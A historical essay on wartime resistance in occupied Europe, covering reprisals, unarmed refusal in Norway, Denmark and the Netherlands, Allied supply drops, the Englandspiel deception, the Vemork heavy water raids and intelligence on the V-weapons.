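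Zhukov studied how different kinds of partisan attack in Belarus affected German reprisals. He combined archival records of destroyed villages, train derailments and attacks on garrisons, by month, for 192 districts. German killings of civilians rose by an estimated 136 per cent in the month after attacks on garrisons (uncertainty range 79 to 211 per cent), but fell by about 45 per cent after rail sabotage.

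In August 1942, after partisans wrecked the railway junction at Slavnoe, Field Marshal Günther von Kluge received orders to burn every village along 137 kilometres of line. General Johann-Georg Richert later testified that he had persuaded Kluge to object, because the army needed the villagers as workers and the burnings would drive them to the partisans. The villages survived, but the Germans still shot 100 people. Richert was on trial for war crimes when he testified, so he had reason to exaggerate his moderation.

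Zhukov tested whether partisans had simply attacked railways in places where the Germans were less violent anyway. He looked at a wave of sabotage in August 1943, when planners in Moscow chose the targets to disrupt German supplies for the battle of Kursk. He compared 507 pairs of similar villages near railways, one close to a derailment and the other not. Over the next three months, reprisals fell more steeply near the derailments, by the equivalent of 28 houses and seven lives per village. The records are the weak point, because Soviet partisans had good reason to overstate their successes. Even if the figures are right, they measure how attacks affected civilians and don't establish whether reprisals prevented later attacks.

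Testing how reprisals and resistance affected each other requires separate local records of both over time. *War of the Waves*, a study of BBC broadcasts to Italy, found no direct monthly measure of resistance for Italian municipalities and used reprisals as a substitute, so its data cannot support such a test. The French database by Monteiro and Kocher might eventually do so, because it records the date, place and scale of both repression and resistance, but their findings so far concern where violence occurred.

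### The policy of waiting

The main Polish and Norwegian undergrounds decided early to hold back most of their fighters until Germany was collapsing or an Allied army was near. In the meantime they recruited, gathered intelligence and carried out limited sabotage.

In Poland the danger of acting sooner was clear by the spring of 1940. Major Henryk Dobrzański had refused to disband his unit after the country's defeat, and he fought the Germans near Kielce although the underground leadership had ordered him to stop. In response, the Germans killed about 700 local villagers. In Norway, two German policemen died in a gunfight with agents from Britain at the fishing village of Telavåg in April 1942. The Germans burned the village and sent 72 of its men to the Sachsenhausen concentration camp, where 31 died. Milorg, Norway's main military underground, pressed Britain's Special Operations Executive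 (SOE), which armed and directed resistance abroad, to avoid actions that would bring more reprisals.

Communists in both countries objected that the Soviet Union needed help immediately and that a movement that never fought would lose its recruits. They had a political interest in saying so, but their second point was fair. An underground also needed practice, and it got little during years of waiting.

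The stronger objection to waiting was that it saved lives only where the occupier left passive people mostly alone. The Germans broadly did so in Norway, though not with its Jews, and Milorg's caution there looks prudent. In Poland the Germans murdered most of the country's Jews before any Allied army arrived. When they began expelling Polish farmers from the Zamość region in late 1942, the Home Army and peasant units fought back without waiting for the front. If Zhukov is right, resisters also had an option between waiting and open combat, because sabotaging railways harmed civilians far less than attacking garrisons.

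The results of waiting also depended on which army arrived. Milorg had about 40,000 members when the German garrison in Norway surrendered in May 1945, and it could help keep order for a government it supported. In Poland, the Home Army's leaders had hoped for a German collapse like that of 1918, with Western help. But the approaching army was Soviet, and Moscow had broken off relations with the Polish government in London in April 1943.

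## Unarmed refusal in Norway, Denmark and the Netherlands

While armed undergrounds in Poland and Norway held back most of their fighters, other people openly refused German demands unarmed. Norwegian teachers would not join a fascist union, Danish shipyard workers walked out and Dutch railwaymen went into hiding. Some refusals made the occupier drop a demand, and others failed within days.

### Why an occupier might give way

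An occupier needs things that its own soldiers cannot easily supply, such as coal, train crews, working schools and obedience to regulations. When people withhold them, the occupier can look for replacements, punish people until they give in, or drop the demand. Replacements are hard to find when the work takes skill or when thousands refuse at once. Punishment can also defeat its purpose, since sending teachers to prison camps leaves schools without staff. Gene Sharp, an American scholar of nonviolent action, built a general theory on this dependence, arguing that rulers lose power when enough people stop cooperating.

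Refusal gives people leverage only if the occupier needs them and will not kill them for refusing. Jews in the Polish ghettos sewed uniforms for the German army, and the Germans murdered most of them anyway. Leverage also depends on which demand people refuse, since Germany could manage without fascist lessons in Norwegian schools far more easily than without Norwegian ports.

### The Norwegian teachers, 1942

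Vidkun Quisling, the leader of Norway's small fascist party, became head of a government under German supervision in February 1942. He wanted a corporate state like Mussolini's, with a compulsory organisation for each profession, and he began with the teachers. One decree enrolled them all in a new union led by the head of the party's paramilitary force. Another made membership in a party youth movement compulsory for everyone between 10 and 18.

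The teachers had prepared for something like this. Sharp's *Tyranny Could Not Quell Them* tells the story largely through Haakon Holmboe, a teacher from Hamar who became a spokesman for the prisoners. In 1941 an anonymous leadership had circulated four points: teachers should refuse to join the party, teach its propaganda, take orders from outside the school authorities or work with its youth movement. Resistance leaders met secretly in Oslo on 11 and 12 February 1942 and agreed on a short letter of refusal. Holmboe received the text in a matchbox at a railway station.

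Every teacher was to copy the letter, sign it and post it to the education ministry on 20 February. It said that the writer could not help to educate children along the youth movement's lines and did not regard himself as a member of the union. The identical wording made it harder for the ministry to tell leaders from followers, and the signatures committed each teacher personally. Between 8,000 and 10,000 of Norway's 12,000 teachers sent the letter, at least twice the 4,000 that Holmboe would have counted as a success.

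The ministry said it would treat the letters as resignations. It also closed the schools for a month, supposedly because they had no fuel. Norwegians across the country offered firewood, and people who had read nothing about the protest in the official press began to ask why the schools had really closed. Tens of thousands of parents sent letters of their own. Most teachers were already paying two per cent of their income into a resistance fund, which could now support colleagues who lost their salaries. Holmboe received a further 20,000 kroner, which he thought came from the government-in-exile in London.

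From 20 March the police arrested about 1,000 teachers, all men. The Zinn Education Project's *Norwegian Teachers Resist Nazi Curriculum* gives a figure of more than 1,300. The Germans held 687 of them at Jørstadmoen, near Lillehammer, on 150 grams of bread a day, and made them crawl and run through deep snow. Only 32 withdrew their protests. On 12 April, 499 teachers began a journey north in cattle trucks and then on a steamer built for 100 passengers. They reached Kirkenes, close to the Arctic front, on 28 April, and another 147 followed in May. The Germans made them unload military supplies, and one man died in an accident.

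The regime was already backing down while the first ship was at sea. When most schools reopened on 8 April, teachers told their classes that they did not belong to the union. On 25 April the ministry issued a long circular that in effect ended the union's activities. On 22 May Quisling went to a school at Stabekk, near Oslo, shouted that the teachers had destroyed everything for him, and had the staff arrested. About 150 sick prisoners later took their colleagues' advice and signed a statement accepting membership so that they could go home. The others did not sign, and the last of them left Kirkenes in November. Hitler eventually told Quisling to abandon the corporate state.

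Sharp wrote for a pacifist weekly and relied heavily on one participant, so he had reasons to present the campaign favourably. But Kochanski, a historian of the resistance who is sceptical about its military value, also credits Norwegian civilians with preventing Quisling from taking control of the schools, according to The Jerusalem Post.

The teachers had defeated Quisling on an issue that Germany could concede without serious loss. Sharp himself notes that the occupiers easily found Norwegian labourers, even for military building work. In late October 1942, with several hundred teachers still at Kirkenes, Norwegian police arrested Jewish men whom the Germans soon deported to Auschwitz, and no refusal comparable to the teachers' stopped the arrests or the deportations.

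### Denmark's cooperation and its collapse

Danish ministers at first protected their institutions by cooperating. Foreign minister Erik Scavenius made large concessions but ruled out the death penalty, Danish participation in the war and racial laws. In the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Escape of the Danish Jews* (2023), the historian Therkel Stræde explains that the Germans never proposed a yellow star for Danish Jews because they knew the government would refuse. The Germans did not want to lose a quiet country and its food exports, which the Danish central bank financed with credit that nobody expected Germany to repay.

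This arrangement broke down in August 1943. After Germany's defeats that year, sabotage increased, and strikes spread through Odense, Aalborg and other towns. Crowds were also angry with the Danish authorities, and in Odense they overturned a Danish police vehicle. Germany demanded a ban on strikes and the death penalty for sabotage. The government refused, and it stopped functioning on 29 August, when the German military commander declared a state of emergency.

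The strikers had ended a policy that many Danes considered dishonourable, but the policy had also protected the country's Jews. Werner Best, Germany's chief representative in Denmark, telegraphed Berlin on 8 September that the time had come to act against the Jews. Hitler approved about a week later. Best claimed after the war that he had tried to prevent the deportation, but Stræde holds him responsible for starting it.

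### The escape to Sweden, October 1943

On 28 September Best told Georg Duckwitz, a German shipping expert at the embassy, that the operation was about to begin. Duckwitz warned leading Danish Social Democrats, who alerted the Jewish community, and worshippers heard the news in the Copenhagen synagogue the next morning. When German police began knocking on doors on the night of 1 October, most families had already left. The police had orders to avoid appearing to loot and usually did not break in, so some people escaped arrest by staying silent at home.

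Friends and strangers hid the fugitives and took them to the coast, and fishermen carried them across the narrow strait to neutral Sweden, often for a high fare. Sweden announced on 2 October that it would accept them, according to the Jewish Foundation for the Righteous. More than 7,000 Jews and nearly 700 non-Jewish relatives crossed in just over three weeks, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Rescue of Danish Jews, fall 1943*. The Germans deported about 470 people to the Theresienstadt ghetto, of whom 423 were still alive when Swedish Red Cross buses brought them out in April 1945.

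Historians disagree about Duckwitz's motives. He described himself as a rescuer, while critics think Best used him. Best could claim that he had rid Denmark of its Jews even if they escaped, and an escape would do less damage to relations with the Danes than mass arrests. Whatever their motives, the warning gave people three days to hide or flee.

Danish help was still essential. More than 300 escape accounts collected just after the war mention an average of 15 helpers each. But Sweden was so close that most families had to hide for only days or weeks. The Germans also handed captured helpers to Danish courts, which treated them leniently, although nobody could have counted on that in advance. Jews in the Netherlands had no neutral country so close, and those in hiding often needed shelter for years.

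### The Copenhagen strike of 1944

In June 1944 Best imposed an evening curfew on Copenhagen in response to sabotage. On 26 June workers at the Burmeister & Wain shipyard went home early, saying the curfew left them no time to tend their allotments. Others joined them, and after the Germans executed eight resisters, the walkouts became a general strike on 30 June. German troops surrounded the city, cut off its water, gas and electricity, and fired on people in the streets. About 100 people died.

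Work resumed within a week. The strikers had suffered heavy losses, but the Germans lifted the evening curfew and took the Schalburg Corps, a hated unit of Danish volunteers in German service, off the streets. Best could lift the curfew without weakening Germany's military position, and he still wanted Danish factories and farms to produce. The Allies had landed in Normandy three weeks earlier, so Germany also had few troops to spare for a long siege of Copenhagen.

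### Three Dutch strikes

Dutch workers took part in large strikes in 1941, 1943 and 1944, for quite different purposes.

| Dates | Occasion | German response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 February 1941 | Germans had seized about 400 Jewish men in Amsterdam | Troops and police shot nine people dead | Strike collapsed; the Germans released none of the deported men |
| 29 April to early May 1943 | Order sending some 300,000 former Dutch soldiers back into captivity | Executions and street shootings killed nearly 200 people | Strike collapsed; most of the former soldiers stayed out of captivity |
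| 17 September 1944 to May 1945 | London called out the railways to help an Allied offensive | Embargo on food shipments, confiscations and destruction of ports | Germans ran their own trains; strike lasted until liberation |

Communists called the February strike, and tram crews, dockers and municipal workers stopped much of Amsterdam. It was a rare public protest against the persecution of Jews, but a two-day strike did not give workers enough leverage to change a policy so central to Nazism. Germany later murdered about three-quarters of the 140,000 Jews in the Netherlands.

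The Dutch strike of 1943 began at a machine factory in Hengelo and spread to mines and farms. Farmers poured away milk instead of delivering it. Most of the strike's lasting effect came from men who hid rather than report for labour in Germany. By 1944 some 350,000 people were in hiding, most of them such men. Another 300,000 were working in Germany, so evasion reduced the labour draft without stopping it.

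On 17 September 1944 Allied airborne troops landed near Arnhem to try to seize a crossing over the Rhine, and the Dutch government-in-exile called a national railway strike in support, at the Allies' request. The last deportation train had left the transit camp at Westerbork only four days earlier. About 30,000 workers went on strike, expecting liberation within days or weeks. By 25 September the Allies had lost the battle at Arnhem, leaving the strikers in occupied territory.

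### How far the railway strike caused the famine

The western Netherlands depended on food from the north-east. Railways had carried about 60 per cent of the country's coal and a similar share of perishable food such as potatoes, and the railway strike began just as the new potato harvest was due. De Zwarte (2021), in *Prevenir los disturbios y las enfermedades*, describes how German officials tried to make Dutch food administrators end the strike. Hans Hirschfeld and Stephanus Louwes, who ran the food supply, refused. They argued that Allied bombing had already made normal rail traffic impossible and that only the Allies could call off a strike the Allies had requested.

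On 27 September Seyss-Inquart, the German commissioner, banned food shipments to the west. The Dutch government in London then considered ending the railway strike, which by then was doing little harm to German transport. Allied headquarters was willing to end it in the west but wanted it to continue farther east. The ministers thought a partial return to work would expose railwaymen to reprisals, and on 2 October told them to stay on strike. The Dutch railway museum's *The railway strike* concludes that the strike's main value was to morale.

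Seyss-Inquart partly lifted the embargo on 16 October and ended it on 8 November, before famine had set in. German generals feared unrest and disease behind their front because they were fighting an Allied army in the south.

Refusal also interfered with efforts to save food. German and Dutch officials recruited workers for the potato harvest that October, but the exiled government warned that the Germans would use the recruits as forced labour. Almost no one else volunteered, and two-thirds of those already enrolled withdrew. Some resistance groups later accepted that they might have been wrong. Their suspicion was understandable, since on 11 November the Germans seized about 52,000 men in Rotterdam and Schiedam for forced labour.

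German forces continued to confiscate barges, fuel and food, and sent nearly 50,000 tonnes of potatoes to Germany in January and February 1945 alone. Coal from the southern province of Limburg could no longer cross the front, and frost closed most canals from 23 December to 30 January. The railway strike probably did the most damage during the freeze, because trains could not replace the icebound barges. Even without the strike, fuel shortages, bombing and German confiscations would have limited train service. By the end of the occupation, official rations in the west had fallen below 370 calories a day. About 20,000 people died, according to *The Hunger Winter* (de Zwarte, 2020), which rejects explanations that blame either the strike or the German embargo alone.

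The strike therefore contributed to the famine, but no one can reliably estimate what share of the deaths it caused. The decision of 2 October to continue the strike is harder to defend than the original call. The ministers knew by then that the offensive had failed, and civilians in the western cities bore most of the hardship that continuing caused.

### What refusal could protect

Sharp argues that unarmed resistance often did more than sabotage or guerrilla fighting to change Quisling's policies. Jacques Semelin, a French historian of civil resistance, argues in *Unarmed Against Hitler* that the main purpose of such resistance was to preserve a society's institutions and protect threatened people until liberation, rather than to defeat the occupier. The Norwegian schools and the Danish escape support this narrower claim well.

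The main objection is that Germany treated these populations unusually mildly. Nazi racial doctrine classed Norwegians, Danes and Dutch as "Germanic", and Hitler hoped to win them over. He instructed Seyss-Inquart to keep Dutch living standards at least as high as Germany's. Denmark's farms gave Germany another reason for restraint. In occupied Poland, the Germans had closed secondary schools and murdered many teachers, so the same letter of refusal would have given its signatories no bargaining power.

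This objection limits how widely the method can be applied, but mild treatment alone did not produce the results. Norwegian teachers kept control of their schools because thousands of them risked prison together. The Germans also did not always spare people they called Germanic. After resisters attacked a German vehicle near the Dutch village of Putten in the autumn of 1944, the Germans deported 601 men to the Neuengamme concentration camp, and only 49 survived.

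None of these actions made the Germans leave. Holmboe, who had good reason to value what the teachers did, told Sharp that they had drawn strength from knowing that others were fighting the war. He said that without outside support against Quisling, "we would never have succeeded".

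## Arms, money and radios from Britain and the United States

Teachers could refuse an order by letter, but saboteurs needed explosives, and guerrillas needed rifles and ammunition. Resisters started with hidden weapons from their defeated armies or weapons stolen from the occupier. For more, they relied mainly on Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), founded in July 1940, and the American Office of Strategic Services (OSS), founded in 1942. Both sent agents, radios, money and weapons, mostly by air.

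### How a drop worked

SOE or OSS first sent in an organiser and a radio operator, usually by parachute. The organiser recruited local helpers and chose a remote field. The operator encoded the field's position and a list of supplies and sent them to England in Morse.

*Air Support for the Underground*, from *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes how a request was handled in 1944 when American B-24 bombers flew from England. Staff in London ranked it against others and sent a list of targets to the air force for approval. The commander of the bomber group then chose the flights he thought feasible that night. The London staff told the agents to listen to the BBC for a prearranged phrase, which meant an aircraft was coming.

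In France, a reception party of about 25 people usually collected a standard airdrop of fifteen containers. They lit fires, and the aircraft's crew flashed a code letter and waited for the correct reply. The pilot then came down to 700 feet or lower, slowed almost to stalling speed and made several runs to drop everything. The reception party had to move the containers, which averaged about 120 kilograms each, hide the parachutes and get the weapons to barns or cellars before a patrol came.

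Boats carried much less. *SOE in France* (Foot, 1966) describes attempts to leave waterproofed stores on the coast of Brittany. A fisherman found one cache and told the Germans, while others found a second and gave the arms to their friends.

Aircraft also delivered cash. SOE had one French section that worked with General Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French in London, and another that was independent of him. The section that worked with de Gaulle parachuted about 1.35 billion francs to its agents between November 1943 and July 1944.

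### Competition for aircraft

SOE needed the same aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) wanted for bombing Germany and hunting submarines. Ritchie explains in *Air Power and Special Operations* that only four-engined bombers could carry useful loads from Egypt or North Africa to most of Yugoslavia. Until the spring of 1943, four Liberators (the British name for the B-24) flew almost all the supplies for Yugoslavia and other Mediterranean countries.

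Crews usually needed moonlight to find a field. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, complained in 1942 that aircraft reserved for SOE did nothing for three weeks of every month. SOE replied that if it lent them for bombing, trained crews might be dead by the next full moon. In June 1943 Churchill wrote that a dozen more aircraft for SOE should have priority "even over the bombing of Germany", but he didn't press for this priority when his target for supplies to Yugoslavia later rose. SOE also weakened its own case by saying that its orders for the Balkans required 680 tons a month, when its 32 aircraft there could carry 278, and then admitting that it had only inferred the larger figure from a directive.

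OSS also had trouble getting aircraft. It asked for an American bomber squadron in May 1943 and waited five months for sixteen planes, according to ARSOF History.

The Allies gained bases in southern Italy that autumn, which brought Yugoslavia within range of ordinary transport planes. The planes could also land on rough airstrips and evacuate wounded Partisans.

### Why deliveries failed

Even in 1944, many flights returned with their loads. The main American group flying from England completed 1,860 of 2,857 attempted sorties. Another group, flying from Italy to the Balkans, had about 1,280 failures. Bad weather caused 661 of these, problems with the reception on the ground caused 486, and mechanical faults caused only 58. One pilot circled over Albania for nearly ninety minutes without getting the correct signal. A flight log published by 644 Squadron records an eight-hour trip to Norway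 in November 1944 in which the crew found fog over the field and made no drop.

More aircraft alone could not solve these problems. In March 1944 headquarters in Italy asked Major Owen Reed, the British officer with the Partisans in Croatia, how many containers he could receive in one night. Reed, whose only staff were two radio operators, replied that mass drops would have to wait until he had more people.

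Radio operators were especially vulnerable. German listening stations in several places took bearings on a transmission, and the point where the bearings crossed gave the operator's rough location. Vans with direction-finding equipment then narrowed the search to a few streets. Operators therefore kept messages short and moved often, which was hard because they carried the set in a suitcase and police checked luggage. If the Germans captured an operator with his codes, they could send messages to London in his name.

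### The Englandspiel

The Germans used captured SOE radios in the Netherlands to deceive London for two years. On 6 March 1942 they arrested Huub Lauwers, an SOE radio operator, in The Hague. Hermann Giskes, who ran German military counter-intelligence in the country, persuaded him to go on transmitting under German control. Lauwers agreed because he expected London to notice that he was leaving out his security check, a deliberate error that SOE had taught him to put into each message.

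SOE's Dutch section ignored the missing check and told Lauwers to prepare for another agent. German and Dutch police working for Giskes met the new man when he landed. They used his radio and codes to arrange more drops, and Giskes was eventually running more than a dozen false radio links. The Germans called the operation the *Englandspiel*, or England game.

London had some excuse at first, because genuine operators often forgot their security checks and poor reception garbled many messages. But Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, became suspicious because the Dutch operators hardly ever made coding mistakes. Agents elsewhere, working in fear and often in bad light, made them constantly. The Dutch section did not act on his warning. Giskes held its agents and also controlled the radio links, which supplied most of what the section knew about them.

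Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from prison in August 1943 and sent a warning through Switzerland. Giskes radioed that the two men had changed sides, and the British imprisoned them for a time when they reached England. Giskes ended the deception on 1 April 1944 with a mocking, uncoded message.

The Germans captured more than fifty agents and killed most of them, many at the Mauthausen concentration camp in September 1944. They also collected about 570 containers, by Giskes's count. The Dutch resistance had received almost nothing from Britain when Allied troops reached the Netherlands that month.

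### How much arrived, and when

The table gives supplies delivered by air. The figures for France come from Foot, and those for Yugoslavia, Albania and Italy come from The Army Air Forces in World War II, with monthly rates for Yugoslavia from Ritchie. The Greek total is inferred from the American share, which was about a third. The Polish total is the usual estimate. For Norway and Denmark, the table counts only known American flights, at three tons each, although British aircraft made most of the deliveries. The Dutch figure is a weight calculated from Giskes's count of containers. An American ton is about a tenth lighter than a British ton.

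| Country | Tons | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10,485 | 1.5 in 1941; 23 in 1942; 586 in 1943; 9,875 in January–September 1944 |
| Yugoslavia | 18,150 | About 45 a month in late 1943; 84 a month in early 1944; 900–1,000 a month from April to September 1944; the rest mostly later |
| Italy | 6,490 | Little before September 1944; over 3,000 in 1945 from American units alone |
| Greece | About 2,700 | Regular flights from March 1943 |
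| Albania | 1,320 | Mostly 1944 |
| Poland | About 600 | Mostly 1944 |
| Norway and Denmark | About 250 (American flights only) | 31 December 1944 to April 1945 |
| Netherlands | About 75, captured by the Germans | 1942–43; resisters received regular supplies only from September 1944 |

France received 94 per cent of its supplies in 1944, and three-fifths of the total after June. Yugoslavia had received only about 3 per cent of its eventual total by March 1944. Resistance movements therefore did most of their recruiting, and suffered many of their losses, before much outside equipment arrived.

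The amounts also had little to do with the size or determination of a movement. The Polish Home Army was one of the largest undergrounds in Europe, but Poland received about 6 per cent as much as France. Aircraft from England had to cross Germany or Denmark to reach Poland and could make the return journey in darkness only on long nights.

### How many French fighters the drops could arm

American planners estimated that a wing of 36 B-17 bombers could arm 1,000 to 1,200 men with rifles, machine guns, grenades and ammunition. On 14 July 1944 one such wing dropped 429 containers. Aircraft from Britain dropped 73,918 containers in France during the war. At the same rate, that would be enough to arm about 170,000 to 210,000 men.

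Some of this never reached a fighter. Foot reports that SOE's Gaullist section assumed the Germans would capture 10 per cent of each month's load and another 10 per cent would go astray. Subtracting that fifth, and adding a proportionate amount for flights from the Mediterranean, again gives roughly 170,000 to 210,000.

The true number was probably lower. Many later loads held mainly ammunition and explosives, and SOE's standard "Load C" contained no guns. Groups also used up supplies as they fought. Only about 15 per cent of the tonnage had arrived by the end of March 1944, enough for perhaps 25,000 to 30,000 men. In June a conservative estimate sent to Allied headquarters put the Maquis, the guerrilla bands in the French countryside, at 16,000 armed men, with 31,800 more waiting for weapons.

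### The heavy water raids

A few trained men could matter more than a large delivery of supplies. The Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in southern Norway, was Germany's main source of heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. German physicists wanted it for an experimental nuclear reactor, and a working reactor could in principle have produced plutonium for a bomb.

SOE parachuted four Norwegians into the area in October 1942 to prepare for British engineers arriving by glider. Both gliders and one of the aircraft towing them crashed in November. The crashes killed some of the 41 men aboard, and the Germans murdered the rest.

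SOE then sent six more Norwegians, who had trained in Britain on a model of the equipment. They joined the first party, and on the night of 27–28 February 1943 nine men climbed through a steep gorge that the Germans had left lightly guarded. They blew up the cells that produced the heavy water, destroyed about 500 kilograms of it and escaped without firing a shot. The plant's engineers had supplied information on where to go and what to destroy.

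Production resumed within months. In November more than 140 American bombers attacked the area, killing about twenty Norwegian civilians, and the Germans decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. Knut Haukelid, one of the February saboteurs, and two local helpers put a bomb on the ferry carrying it. The ferry sank on 20 February 1944, killing fourteen Norwegians and four Germans.

Historians have since doubted that any of this prevented a German bomb. By the summer of 1942 the German army had concluded that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. The physicists never built a working reactor. The raids made their experiments harder, but they lacked more than heavy water. Allied leaders did not know this in 1943, and given what they knew, it was reasonable to risk a dozen men to stop a possible bomb. Sinking the ferry is harder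 to justify, because it killed civilians to delay a programme that was further from success than the Allies feared.

### What the suppliers could control

Because London decided where aircraft went, it could influence when and how resisters fought. In 1942 the British chiefs of staff told SOE to avoid "premature large scale risings". In 1943 they wanted Greek guerrillas to increase their resistance, partly to draw German attention away from the coming invasion of Sicily.

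Supplies also affected political rivalries. Most of the money that SOE's Gaullist section sent to France went to movements likely to support de Gaulle. Foot argues that SOE, by arming and training non-communist groups, prevented an easy communist takeover later. In Yugoslavia, Britain stopped supplying the Chetniks in late 1943 and backed Tito.

Britain had limited control over the resistance movements it armed. It could not take back weapons once it had dropped them, and some movements had other sources. Tito's Partisans, for example, used captured Italian arms. British policy was also inconsistent at times. Van Hook (1997), in *Britain and the French Resistance 1940-1942*, argues that Britain built up de Gaulle while keeping other options open, which confused both the resisters and its own officials.

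*Evaluating Resistance Operations in Western Europe during World War II* (Seeger, 2021) reviews a history of western Europe by Wieviorka, who argues that resistance movements could not have developed effectively on their own but rejects the idea that the Allies simply controlled them. French communists, for example, accepted Allied weapons but planned strikes and a general insurrection, while de Gaulle wanted a short rising timed to the Allied advance.

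### Whether SOE was worth its aircraft

One SOE staff officer thought the organisation "was only just worth it". According to Stuttaford's *Facing Impossible Odds* (2022), Kochanski is inclined to agree in military terms, but adds that SOE's agents showed resisters that the Allies had not abandoned them. That encouragement mattered most in the early years, when SOE could deliver little else.

SOE's defenders claim more. Foot cites a July 1945 report from Allied supreme headquarters, which concluded that without SOE's organisation, equipment and training, resistance would have had "no military value". He also writes that German and Allied generals believed SOE had shortened the European war by about six months. Foot had served with British special forces and had official support for his book, though he says its views are his own. The headquarters report is stronger evidence that resisters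 needed SOE than that SOE made the best use of its aircraft, because it did not compare the drops with what the crews might have done elsewhere.

The Allies gave up the most by assigning aircraft to the resistance in 1942, when a long-range Liberator could instead protect Atlantic convoys and SOE had few organised groups to supply. By 1944 they had far more bombers. On the morning of 14 July 1944, 322 American B-17s dropped nearly 500 tons of supplies to the Maquis, compared with 586 tons for France in all of 1943, and lost no aircraft.

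## Intelligence sent to the Allies by resistance networks

Some of the aircraft and boats that took supplies to the resistance came back with sketches of gun positions, notes on troop trains and copies of German plans. Moorehead (2022), in *Has the role of resistance in the second world war been exaggerated?*, reports Kochanski's conclusion that resistance was useful but not crucial, except in providing intelligence. Testing that claim requires establishing whether the Allies believed the reports that reached London and what they did in response.

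After the German victories of 1940, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6) had few officers left on the continent, and those were in neutral countries. Tebinka (2001), in *British and Polish Intelligence Services*, explains that SIS could rebuild only by working with the governments that had fled to London. The Polish service had the most to offer, with agents in France, Belgium and North Africa as well as in Poland. Poland in Exile's *Polish Counter-Intelligence Operations* traces the service's growth from 30 agents to more than 1,666.

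### How a network worked

The best sources had ordinary reasons to be near the information. A docker could count submarines, a railway clerk could see where a division's trains were going, and an interpreter in a German office could read the papers on the desk. Each source usually knew only one contact, so an arrest would expose few others. The source left a note at a shop or flat, and a courier took it to a regional chief, who passed it to a central office. A few people there compared the reports, removed duplicates, and typed or photographed the rest. A raid on this office could ruin the whole network, because all its reports ended up there.

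Urgent news went by radio. Chemins de mémoire describes the surviving French radio messages as short typed texts, exchanged in Morse between stations in London and Algiers and operators in France who used code names. Operators could not send maps in Morse and had to keep their messages short, so bulky material went by small aircraft, by fishing boat or on foot into Spain or Switzerland, which could take weeks. Mulley, in *Resistance Movements*, says the Polish-born courier Krystyna Skarbek hid rolls of microfilm in her gloves. The microfilm held some of the first evidence to reach Churchill that Germany was preparing to attack the Soviet Union.

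Intelligence staff in London could seldom rely on an agent's report alone. Agents passed on rumours and misunderstood machinery, and the Germans might even be writing the messages themselves, as they did in the Englandspiel. Staff therefore checked reports against air photographs and decrypted German signals, but these sources also had gaps. Code-breakers could read only what the Germans sent by radio, and German garrisons in the west used telephone and teleprinter lines for much of their communication. A photograph might show a new concrete building but not its purpose. Agents could often explain what the building was for or tell the air force where to look.

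### From Peenemünde to the raid of August 1943

Germany developed two long-range weapons at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft, and the V-2 was a rocket that fell faster than sound. In November 1939, an anonymous letter to the British embassy in Oslo described work on long-range rockets. Walker (1967), reviewing David Irving's *The Mare's Nest* for the CIA's journal, finds that British intelligence ignored the rocket until March 1943, when hidden microphones recorded one captured German general mentioning it to another. Irving later became notorious as a Holocaust denier, but the evidence for this conversation does not depend on his word.

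Foreign labourers at Peenemünde also supplied some of the early evidence. According to the Australian War Memorial's *Book Review* of an official Anglo-Polish history, a labourer from Luxembourg smuggled out the first news of the construction work through Switzerland. Polish accounts also credit Home Army sources among the workers, which is plausible but hard to confirm from British records. Very few original Polish reports on the V-weapons survive in those records, all from 1944, and it is often unclear whether reports from 1943 came from Polish or French agents.

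The Royal Air Force photographed the site, and the *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943), dated 26 June, concluded that the only immediate countermeasure was to bomb it. Nearly 600 bombers attacked the site on the night of 17–18 August 1943. They killed about 700 people, most of them foreign labourers in a camp that the first bombs hit by mistake. The RAF lost 40 aircraft.

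Popular accounts often give Jeannie Rousseau much of the credit for this raid. She was a young interpreter for a French industrialists' association in Paris and reported to Georges Lamarque, who ran a small group called the Druids. Ignatius (1998), in *After Five Decades, a Spy Tells Her Tale*, describes her method from an interview. She spent evenings with German officers who knew about the rockets and repeatedly told them that such a weapon was impossible. One officer produced a document on the passes needed to enter Peenemünde, and others showed her drawings. She then went to Lamarque's flat and wrote down what she remembered, word for word, including terms she did not understand.

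Her best-known report cannot have prompted the raid, because Ignatius himself dates the report to September 1943, though her earlier messages may have contributed. The report was right that the new weapon would rise almost vertically into the stratosphere, but it also repeated a German officer's estimate that 50 to 100 such weapons could destroy London. Germany eventually fired more than 1,300 V-2s at the city, killing about 2,700 people. Lamarque trusted his source completely but warned London that the material looked preposterous, and readers there had no easy way to tell which parts to believe.

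Estimates of the V-2 delay caused by the raid range from about four weeks to six months, and most are close to two months. The Germans had to repair the works, and they moved production to tunnels in the Harz mountains, where they worked thousands of concentration camp prisoners to death. But test rockets were still breaking up in the air in 1944, so some of the time lost to bomb damage may not have postponed the first attack on London. Officials at a 1993 CIA ceremony for Rousseau said the raid had also delayed the V-1. That is doubtful, because the bombers were attacking the army's rocket works and largely spared the nearby airfield where the air force tested the V-1.

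### Rocket parts from Poland and launching sites in France

After the raid the Germans moved their rocket tests to Blizna, in south-eastern Poland, and Home Army teams raced German patrols to the crash sites. In May 1944 one rocket came down almost intact beside the river Bug. Local resisters hid it, and scientists in Warsaw studied its fuel and radio equipment. On the night of 25–26 July a transport plane from Italy landed in a field near Tarnów to collect the most important parts and a courier with the scientists' report. Its wheels sank into the mud, and the crew needed several attempts to take off. Polish Heritage Society UK's *The Polish Section of S.O.E. and Poland's 'Silent and Unseen' 1940-1945* (2017) counts only three such landings in Poland during the war.

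The parts helped to correct a serious overestimate of the rocket's size. In 1943 British experts had thought that it weighed 40 tons or more and carried up to ten tons of explosive. Weapons and Warfare gives the true figures as just under 13 tons and about one ton. R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's head of scientific intelligence, had the weight roughly right by late August 1944, but he also had evidence from another wrecked V-2, obtained from neutral Sweden, and from decrypts and prisoners' statements. The first V-2 hit London on 8 September. Nobody could shoot one down, and the attacks ended only in March 1945, when the Allied advance forced the launching crews out of the Netherlands.

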